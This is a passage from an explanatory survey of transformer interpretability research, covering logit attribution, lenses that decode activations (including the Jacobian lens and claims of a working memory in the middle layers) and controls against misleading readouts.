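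Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer heads *induction heads*. They tested these heads on random sequences of tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words usually follow each other don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The stored fact about "Harry" is useful because a later head can use it to determine where to attend, and it need not be a guess about the word after "Potter".

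This is strong evidence for one kind of message in one small model. A software bug had distorted the paper's diagram of which heads read from which. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads, but the link to the previous-token head remained. Elhage and colleagues reported that large models also form many induction heads that work in basically the same way. However, they had little success understanding MLPs, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

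### Direct logit attribution

Elhage and colleagues accepted that the logit lens relies on the same linear structure, but argued that the stream is the wrong object to study, since it is only a sum of what many components wrote. They preferred to connect each component to the logits separately. *Direct logit attribution* does this for a particular input. With $e_v$ as the unembedding row for token $v$ and the final normalisation absorbed into it, the logit splits into one term per component:

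$$z_v = e_v\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(e_v\cdot\mathrm{Attn}_k + e_v\cdot\mathrm{MLP}_k\big).$$

The logit lens at layer $\ell$ sums the terms up to that layer, whereas attribution keeps them separate. An attention term splits further into one share for each head and each position that the head attends to.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) applied this to grammar in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. After "A report about the Impressionists", the smallest GPT-2 gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. The verb must agree with "report", even though the plural "Impressionists" comes right before it. Their method traced the model's preference for "has" to "report".

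Tracing a logit back to a word takes an extra step, because by the middle layers each position contains information from several words. Ferrando and colleagues divide a position's contribution in proportion to the words mixed into it. If a position adds 10 to a logit and half of its content came from "upon", then "upon" receives 5. On a set of grammatical tests, this method identified the decisive words better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. The proportional split is in some tension with the shared-channel view, in which a head can read one message from a position and ignore the rest.

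The measure also counts only direct contributions. In the toy model with "France" and "Paris", layer 1's share of the "Paris" logit is zero, even if layer 2 could not have produced "Paris" without layer 1's output. A component will therefore look unimportant if only other components use its output. Attribution can also mislead about the components to which it gives large shares.

### Storing information for later positions

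Training itself gives a reason to expect content that has nothing to do with the next token. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, set the reason out in terms of gradients. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$ of a text with $T$ tokens, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as used at position $i$. Later positions read earlier ones through attention, so what happens at position $i$ affects $\ell_i$ and every later loss. The gradient of the average loss is

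$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets trains position $i$ to predict its next token, and the remaining terms train it to help later positions predict theirs. In a text of 1,000 tokens, position 10 has one term of its own and 989 from later positions, though the terms are not all equally large.

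The architecture limits which layers can store information for later positions. An attention module reads earlier positions as they stood just before its own layer. No later position can read the last layer's output, so that output serves only the current prediction. Lower layers can contribute to the current prediction and also store information for later positions. Under the shared-channel view, we would therefore also expect readouts to look more like predictions towards the top of a model.

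Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the information that "Michael" came before. The MLPs then act like a database and add what the model has learned about Michael Jordan, including "basketball" and "Chicago".

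All this happens at the name, before the model has processed the words that indicate the answer is a sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to directly follow "Jordan", so it makes little sense as a draft of the next token. Attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Nanda is summarising earlier research on factual recall, including his own, and offers the case as an aid to intuition.

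### Reading several tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they wanted to know whether "York" can already be recovered from the activation at "in".

Pal and colleagues tried two kinds of linear map, one that predicts the later token's final state and one that predicts its scores directly. They also transplanted the activation into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. The best method replaced this fixed prompt with ten vectors, trained separately for each layer so that the transplanted activation would lead the model to the same continuation as in the original context.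 They trained these vectors on 10,000 positions from the Pile and tested them on 1,000 others.

The trained prompt recovered GPT-J's own choice for the token after next more than 48% of the time. Accuracy peaked at layer 14, in the middle of the network. A table listing the most common successor of each token would score 20.1%. The linear maps did worse than the trained prompt on every type of token, so a lens that uses only a linear map cannot recover some of this information.

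Pal and colleagues measured the 48% accuracy only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text. The run after the transplant also received that next token as input, so the model had both "New" and the transplanted activation when it produced "York". Accuracy was 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%.

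The results in *Future Lens* can't show whether the model stores information for later use. An activation that leads to "New" because the answer is New York will also reveal "York", even if the model does no extra computation for the later token. Wu and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Monea and colleagues, call this the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis. Under their alternative, "pre-caching", a position computes information that helps later predictions but not its own. Wu and colleagues found pre-caching in the Pythia models, and more of it in the larger ones.

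### Giving the two jobs separate places

Monea and colleagues hypothesised that predicting the next token and storing information for later compete when they share one activation, and that separating them would produce a better model. They inserted the same extra token after every token of the text, and the model makes its predictions at these extra tokens. Later positions can attend to all the ordinary tokens, but to the extra ones only within a recent window of 64. The ordinary positions thus specialise in storage. The change adds almost no parameters.

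An extra token also gives the model an extra step of computation, which might help by itself, so Monea and colleagues trained two controls. One has the extra step but stores its long-term information at the same tokens where it predicts. The other keeps both kinds of token in memory permanently. The table shows the loss on held-out text (lower is better) after training on 20 billion tokens.

| Design | 53 million parameters | 1.678 billion parameters |
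|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.107 | 2.458 |
| Extra step, prediction and storage together | 3.086 | 2.410 |
| Extra step, everything kept in memory | 3.073 | 2.411 |
| Prediction and storage separated | 3.065 | 2.390 |

The separated design had the lowest loss at all five sizes tested, and it raised average accuracy on five standard benchmarks by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points. But much of the gain comes from the extra step. At the largest size, the control that stores and predicts in the same place achieves 0.048 of the 0.068 improvement in loss over a standard transformer. Separation adds about 0.02 at every size, and a check with three training runs at one size found this effect to be statistically significant.

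Measurements inside the trained models fit the proposed explanation. At every distance measured, the ordinary tokens in the separated design received more gradient from later losses, relative to the gradient from their own prediction, than positions in a standard transformer did. The extra tokens received less. Cutting off stored information more than 64 tokens back also harmed the separated design more than the control that predicts and stores together.

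If separating two jobs helps, an ordinary transformer must be doing both, and they must interfere with each other to some extent. The experiment doesn't identify which part of an ordinary activation serves which job, and the largest model was small by the standards of 2026. Each training step also takes up to twice as long.

### Models with several streams

Other designs change the stream itself. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace it with several parallel streams and learn how to mix them. The usual motivation, given in *KromHC* (2026), is that a single stream forces all information along one path, which may limit very deep networks. *mHC* (2025), from DeepSeek, reports that unrestricted mixing made training severely unstable because information could no longer pass through a layer unchanged. It proposes *manifold-constrained hyper-connections*, which restrict the mixing, and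 DeepSeek adopted them for the V4 models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

With $n$ streams of width $d$, the state at one position is a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, and a layer updates it as

$$X_\ell = H_{\mathrm{res}}X_{\ell-1} + H_{\mathrm{post}}^{\top}F_\ell(H_{\mathrm{pre}}X_{\ell-1}).$$

$H_{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the streams into the layer's input vector, $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation, and $H_{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the result over the streams. $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams with each other. Its entries are never negative, and each row and column adds up to one.

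In an ordinary transformer, a message stays where a component wrote it, but here it can spread to other streams. Suppose there are two streams, and at each layer each one keeps 0.7 of its own content and takes 0.3 of the other's. A message of size 1 in the first stream becomes 0.7 and 0.3 after one layer, then 0.58 and 0.42 after two. The total is still 1 because the columns of $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ add up to one. The sum of all the streams therefore behaves like an ordinary residual stream, to which each layer adds a multiple of its output.

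One way to apply the logit lens to multiple streams is to decode that sum, but each layer reads its own weighted combination of streams, which may differ from the sum. The virtual weights connecting two components are still $W_I^2 W_O^1$, now multiplied by a number that depends on the mixing at all the layers in between. Because the mixing can vary with the input, the strength of the connection can too. In DeepSeek's version, none of the mixing values is negative, so mixing can weaken a connection but can't reverse its sign.

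Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, numbered 0 to 3. At a given layer they set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's output distribution this repaired. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired 75% to 81% of the damage on average. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%, although the two had fairly similar contents.

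Each stream alone repaired at least 58%, so the four hold largely overlapping information. A reader who decodes one of them would probably see much of what the others contain, but couldn't assume that the model relies on each stream equally. The model was also weak, passing a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so Peng and colleagues couldn't test how the streams carry facts. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) instead trains the streams on different objectives from the start. If this division holds in large models, a reader would know in advance what each stream is for.

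### What the view predicts

Components in any transformer communicate through the residual stream by construction. The empirical claim is that much of the information they pass on is not a provisional prediction of the next token.

If the residual stream is a shared channel, a lens should sometimes return intermediate concepts, such as "spider" in the web-spinning prompt. In Nanda's example, a model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 step by step in a single pass needs to represent 7 somewhere, and later layers can get it only from the stream. The Jacobian lens, which also counts effects on later tokens, should be better suited to finding these concepts.

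On this view, some messages should be invisible to any lens based on the vocabulary. Nanda expects a concept that many components use to have one consistent direction, much as programmers give widely used code a standard interface. A concept that passes between only two components may have a private direction. The view is therefore hard to refute with readouts alone, because its defenders can always say that a missing message is in a direction the lens doesn't cover.

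Interventions offer a stricter test. Suppose a researcher removes the "basketball" direction at "Jordan" in a middle layer. If that direction stores a fact, removing it should barely change the prediction for the word right after "Jordan". The model should get worse at completing "plays the sport of" but still answer "Chicago" when asked about Jordan's city. If removing such directions mostly changed the next word and left later answers alone, the refinement view would explain the results better.

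## The Jacobian lens and the claim of a working memory in the middle layers

The shared-channel view predicts that the residual stream holds intermediate concepts, but it provides no method for finding them. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed one in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method looks for anything the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. They also go further than earlier defenders of the view, arguing that the middle layers keep a small, changing set of concepts in a format that many components can read, and that the model reasons with this set much as a person uses working memory. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

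### From a derivative to a list of words

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is built from how a small change in a middle layer affects the end of the network.

1. Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and change it by a small vector $\delta$. The change passes up through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. At each position $t' \geq t$, the final state changes by approximately
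$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$
This matrix of derivatives is a *Jacobian*. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final state per unit change in the $j$-th number of the activation.
2. Average the Jacobians over all starting positions, all positions from there onwards, and many prompts:
$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$
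3. To read an activation, multiply it by this one fixed matrix, then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:
$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens is not trained to match the model's output.

The readout in step 3 is an approximation, even on the prompts used to build the lens. A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by it, as if the rest of the network were linear and had the same slope on every prompt.

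### Why the lens averages over prompts

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general disposition to output a word and how it is using that word in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many prompts to isolate the general disposition.

The toy model with "France" and "Paris" illustrates this once we specify how its second layer works. Suppose that when a prompt asks for a capital, layer 2 multiplies the "France" coordinate by (−0.5, 1.5) and adds the result to the stream. On all other prompts it adds nothing. The champagne prompt then still takes the state from (2, 0) to (1, 3). The Jacobian for a capital prompt, and the average over ten prompts of which one asks for a capital, are

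$$J_{\text{capital}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{average}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0 \\ 0.15 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying (2, 0) by the single-prompt matrix gives (1, 3), and the readout puts "Paris", the answer, at 0.88. Multiplying it by the average matrix gives (1.9, 0.3), and the readout puts "France", the concept from which the model works out the answer, at 0.82.

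The choice of prompts matters in this example. If nine of the ten prompts were requests for capital cities, the averaged lens would also return "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues sampled their prompts from text resembling Claude's pretraining data, and the narrower selections they tried gave no meaningful improvement.

### Cost and variants

The default lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence needs one forward pass, then one backward pass (which computes derivatives) for every dimension of the residual stream. For the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, that would be 768,000 backward passes, or 7,680 with only ten sequences. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from ten sequences already recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses did, and more data brought modest gains. Once the matrices are computed, reading a layer takes one matrix multiplication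 in addition to the usual unembedding.

A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of a starting position and a same-or-later position, and only 128 of them (1.6%) pair a position with itself. Most of the effects in the average are therefore on later tokens, although individual same-position effects may be much larger.

Gurnee and colleagues also built lenses that count only effects at the same position, or only those at later positions, and lenses that hold the attention weights fixed. The results were fairly consistent. Their lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

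### The J-space

Each token has its own row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows *J-lens vectors*. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation.

A vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce practically any activation, usually in many ways. The *J-space* is therefore defined by a restriction. It contains only the points that a few J-lens vectors $v_q$ can produce with weights that are never negative:

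$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{q\in S} c_q v_q \;:\; |S|\leq k,\; c_q \geq 0\Big\}.$$

The number $k$ is usually 25 or less. In the toy model's last layer, where the J-lens vectors are just the unembedding rows, setting $k$ to 1 gives three rays from the origin. The point on these rays nearest to the state (1, 3) is (0, 3), on the "Paris" ray. The difference between the state and that point, (1, 0), is the state's non-J-space component. The point (0, 3) accounts for nine-tenths of the state's squared length.

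The share is much smaller in Sonnet 4.5, where the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations at any layer, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. The limit of 25 also comes from a comparison with random directions. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors until one more improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors at that point was about 25.

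Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words, and Gurnee and colleagues checked at each comma which list words ranked in the readout's top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were related, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the model was representing the shared category through its members. The readout is therefore a poor guide to which individual words the model remembers.

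### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly uninterpretable. From there to about layer 92, they contain nameable concepts that often persist across neighbouring positions. Gurnee and colleagues call this band the workspace. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the next token.

Several measurements change at similar depths. For example, the lens's agreement with the model's next token rises slowly through the middle band and then jumps near the end. In some models the transitions are more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

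These measurements all rely on the J-lens, so the first boundary might only mark where the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't involve it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. Writing $h(\alpha)$ for the resulting activation at some layer, its place on the line between the two pure cases is

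$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0))\cdot(h(1)-h(0))}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

$s$ is 0 for pure country B and 1 for pure country A. Over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$ in the early layers. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between the two.

The model therefore settles on one reading of an ambiguous word at that depth, at least for country names. It might do so whether or not the layers above contained a working memory.

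### Arithmetic while copying a sentence

The clearest illustration of the claim is an experiment in which the model does a calculation without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on working out 3² − 2. They applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", where the next token to copy was "edly".

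The lower readable layers returned "arithmetic" and "math". Higher layers returned "nine", the value of 3², and layers above those returned "seven", the answer, along with "answer" and "equals". In the final layers the readout changed to "edly". The output contained only the copied sentence.

They repeated the test over many trials and several Claude models, using both sums and categories such as citrus fruits. A trial counted as a success if the target concept ranked first at any layer and position while the model copied the text. Although this criterion is generous, the success rate was about zero without an instruction to think of the concept. With the instruction, the rate was substantial and tended to be higher in larger models. Telling the model to ignore the concept produced a lower rate, but not zero. In some phrasings, merely mentioning the concept worked almost as well as asking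 the model to focus on it.

This result is hard to explain with the refinement view, because "seven" is a poor draft of "edly" and isn't a draft of any later word in the sentence. The order of the readouts also matches the order of the calculation. Opus 4.5 gave a similar sequence for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has two intermediate results. At the last position, 21 ranked first at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the correct answer, 49, only at the end.

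The copying experiment does not show that the model used "nine" to reach "seven". Gurnee and colleagues ran separate swap and ablation experiments to test whether the model uses intermediate concepts.

### Why a model might keep a working memory

Two of Nanda's points are reasons to expect something like this in advance. The first is his example of (3 + 4) × 2, where later layers can get the 7 only from the residual stream. The second is that a concept many components need should have one consistent direction.

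A shared format reduces the number of codes that components need. Suppose 30 components may need to write the name of a country to the stream and 40 may need to read it. If every pair used a private code, they would need up to 1,200 codes. With a shared code, each component has to learn only one. A shared code also works when the prompt determines which components will need the concept, because the writing component doesn't have to tailor its output to a particular reader. For example, "France" may be needed for a question about a capital, a language or a currency.

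This argument makes a shared memory plausible, but it doesn't explain why the memory should consist of words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words are convenient because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary needs little translation into output. They expect that the memory of a model that generates images might also develop a visual part.

They also looked for signs of sharing in the model's weights. In one test, they fed a single direction into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with the size of the outputs from random directions. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs roughly ten times as large as random directions did. The directions in which individual MLP neurons write produced outputs about as large as those from random directions.

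The paper's title compares this memory with global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which specialised brain processes mostly run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that they can all use. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's neural version, call the finding a landmark but have reservations. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. They do not think this has been fully demonstrated in Claude, although the experiment with blended countries, added after their first draft, points that way. Claude's 25 concepts also far exceed the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, though many of the 25 may be redundant. They add that the J-space has no dedicated neurons, and that a transformer's forward pass lacks the self-sustaining loops of activity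 that maintain the brain's workspace. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events. Anthropic wrote in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), its summary for general readers, that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious as people are or feels anything.

### The J-lens as a regression

Two groups have since worked out what kinds of direction the J-lens favours. In August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, related the averaged Jacobian to ordinary linear regression. Let $h$ be a middle-layer activation and $y$ the average of the final states from that position onwards. The best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$ has the slope

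$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

By Stein's lemma, if $h$ is normally distributed and $y$ is a reasonably smooth function of $h$, the average derivative of $y$ equals $W^*$. In that case, $J_\ell h$ would be, up to a constant, the best linear prediction of the average future state. The J-lens would then be closer to a statistical predictor than its causal definition suggests.

The average derivative and the regression slope can differ for other distributions. For example, if $y = h^3$, both are 3 when $h$ is standard normal, but when $h$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 and the slope is 0.6.

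*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects to the regression account because real activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they found that the error from assuming normality and the error from treating the network as linear both shrink towards the final layer. Large errors in the early layers could explain why the readouts there are unintelligible. If so, the lower boundary of the middle band would partly reflect a failure of the lens.

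### Short horizons and sparse concepts

Yan and colleagues then measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, using the squared size of each pair's Jacobian. A small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these linked a position to itself or to its near neighbours. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues call the first group *short horizons* and the second *sparse concepts*.

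To test whether the remaining pairs are mostly noise, they rebuilt the lens from selected pairs. The table shows averages over six tasks with known intermediate concepts. The middle column shows the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, where the text's next token is ranked first. The last column shows the number of layer and position combinations where an intermediate concept is in the top ten.

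| Position pairs in the average | Layers showing the next token | Places showing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Dropping the weakest 80% of pairs improved the lens. An attempt to separate the lens's two functions by removing the same-position pairs failed, because it hurt the recovery of both concepts and next tokens.

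Keeping only the same-position pairs reduced concept recovery by less than a tenth. On these tasks, most of what the J-lens recovers doesn't depend on counting effects on later tokens. This doesn't quite fit the shared-channel view, which led us to expect that intermediate concepts were visible because of those effects. The evidence comes from one model and lenses built from 200 examples, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

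### Magnitude and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues published a different theory in October 2026, borrowing from the study of how small disturbances grow or die out in dynamical systems. Let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from a given layer to the final state $\tau$ positions later. Averaging over contexts and over distances $\tau$ (the *lags*) gives the lens matrix $J$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they define

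$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K v\rVert}.$$

The *magnitude* $a$ is the average size of the effect that a push along $v$ has on the final states. The *lag coherence* $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position, and it falls towards 0 if the effects at different positions cancel. The *context coherence* $\rho_c$ does the same for different contexts. When the three are multiplied, the denominators cancel:

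$$\lVert J v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

A small calculation shows how much coherence matters. Suppose there are two contexts and two lags, and all effects lie along one line, so a single number describes each effect.

| Direction | Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Weight in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
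| Changes with position | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Changes with context | 3, 3 | −2, −2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The steady direction gets twice the weight of the other two, although its average effect is less than half as large. A token's J-lens vector combines directions like these, giving more weight to those whose effects don't cancel out in the averaging and that align with the token's unembedding row.

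Several findings about the J-space look less surprising given how the lens weights effects. A document's topic affects many later words in a similar way, whereas a word's part of speech matters briefly and differently from one word to the next. A lens that gives more weight to steady effects will therefore tend to pick up topics and miss grammar. Gurnee and colleagues did find that features outside the J-space were mostly syntax and bookkeeping. When a model is told to keep thinking about citrus fruits or a sum while copying a sentence, the instruction applies to the whole sentence, so the lens should pick up that content too. The lens also gives more weight to directions with large effects on the final state, which partly explains why the MLPs strongly amplify the directions it finds.

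The small share of variance also has a simple explanation. All three factors describe what the network does with a direction, and none depends on how much the activations vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. A share of under 10% is therefore not by itself evidence of a small privileged store.

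They tested the theory on two-layer transformers with a stream 128 numbers wide, trained on sequences generated by three independent hidden variables. They varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated through its values, and how often another signal reversed its meaning. The J-lens ranked the variables in nearly the order the theory predicted, though the results for context were the noisiest. A modified lens could be tuned to variables that change quickly from token to token, which suggests one could build a similar lens for syntax.

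Ostrow and colleagues say their main limitation is that they used toy models. Their formula also starts at the next position, so it leaves out effects at the same position, which Yan and colleagues found to be among the largest. Ostrow and colleagues do not claim to refute the workspace interpretation. A bias towards steady, influential directions explains which concepts the lens finds, but a model could still use those concepts as a working memory.

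### Limits that the lens's inventors acknowledge

The J-lens can only show concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognise that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues experimented with a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words, including ones that span several tokens. It derives each word's direction from the average activation in passages written to lead up to that word. The template lens recovered "photosynthesis" as an intermediate concept where the J-lens showed only "phot". But computing each word's direction takes a few hundred forward passes, and like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of an intermediate concept.

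A readout also leaves out the relations between its concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. A working memory for reasoning would presumably need to track such relations, and Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well do so in a form that a flat list can't display.

Some readouts in the middle band make no sense to readers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without a one-token name, or from content that people fail to recognise. They have not measured how common such readouts are. They also leave open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form the lens can't read.

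## The view that a decoded word proves little until it is tested

On the sceptical view, sensible readouts are more likely to mislead than nonsensical ones, because a plausible word can be mistaken for a discovery about the model. Someone may have found the word only by searching through many readouts. It may reflect information that the model never uses, or that one layer writes and a later layer erases. If the decoder answers in whole sentences, the content may come from the decoder rather than the model.

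### A lens always returns a word

The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so some token ranks first whatever vector goes in. In the toy model with "France" and "Paris", the arbitrary vector (−3, 0.5) decodes to "the" with a probability of 0.88, so even a high-probability readout may be meaningless.

Searching more readouts makes accidental hits more likely. Suppose a researcher looks for "spider" among the top ten tokens at 48 layers and 20 positions of the largest GPT-2, which makes 960 readouts. If each readout were ten random tokens from the vocabulary of 50,257, "spider" would turn up at least once in 17% of such searches. If any of ten related words counted as a hit, 85% of searches would find one. Real readouts aren't random draws, because neighbouring layers give similar lists and common tokens appear more often. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate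 of accidental hits for the lens they use.

Published scores can depend heavily on this kind of search. *Patchscopes* is a method that inserts an activation into a second prompt and lets a language model continue the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers generally try inserting the activation at every layer of the decoding model and count the answer as correct if any of the outputs contains it. Under this scoring, Patchscopes named an athlete's sport correctly 73% of the time, averaged over 15 source layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one source layer and one insertion layer, the figure was 16%. A decoder that was right by luck 1% of the time would score more than 25% with 32 independent tries.

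The choice of examples matters too. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students learned to use the logit lens and then tried it on their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting. One student wanted to see whether the model prepares a rhyme in its middle layers. The first prompt produced a common word that didn't rhyme, and only a revised prompt gave the intended result, with near-rhyming tokens in the middle layers. Revising a prompt is normal when exploring, but the revised prompt isn't a fair test of the idea.

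Baselines can show how much of a result comes from the lens and the search:

- Random directions, decoded in the same way, show which words the lens returns for no reason. They should have the same length as real activations and preferably the same average, because some lenses favour certain tokens on every input. Geva and colleagues used such a baseline for their MLP vectors.
- Shuffled layers test claims about depth. If the map fitted to layer 20 decodes layer 10 equally well, the fitting has added little. For a claim about order, a researcher can shuffle the readouts themselves. Three intermediate results appear in the right order by chance one time in six.
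- Prompts without the concept test whether the word depends on the content. If "spins webs" becomes "builds dams", "spider" should drop out of the readout, and "beaver" should ideally replace it.

Some methods need a further control because they take their candidate words from the prompt. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes one in which researchers keep the candidate list fixed, swap in an activation from a different prompt, and see whether the ranking changes.

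Good baselines can rule out accidental hits. In the J-lens test where Claude copied a sentence while thinking of a concept, the success rate was about zero without the instruction to think of it, so chance can't explain the result. The readout therefore depends on the instruction, but the model might still not use what the lens displays.

### Information that the model may not use

The clearest discussion of unused information comes from research on *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation. A probe with high accuracy might be reading the property from the activation, or it might have learned the task itself from incidental clues.

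Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to separate these cases. In a control task, each word type gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For example, a probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence about the activation. A simpler probe that scores 92% and 50% would be better evidence, because its selectivity is 42 points. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. They cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even an untrained network appear to carry out a chosen computation.

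The logit lens has no trained parameters, so it can't memorise labels. The tuned lens has many, though it learns from the model's own outputs instead of labels that a researcher supplies. But a control task tests only whether a decoder's accuracy could come from its own training instead of from the activation. Even when the information is present in the activation, later layers may not use it.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much apparently irrelevant information survives at different stages. They showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" Many of the pictures were computer-generated scenes containing three to ten objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues then trained probes to recover details of the scene, whether or not the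 question had mentioned them.

The table shows results for LLaVA-7B. The first two columns are accuracies that give equal weight to each possible answer, and the last is the average error in the number of other objects. The second and third rows use the same quantity of numbers.

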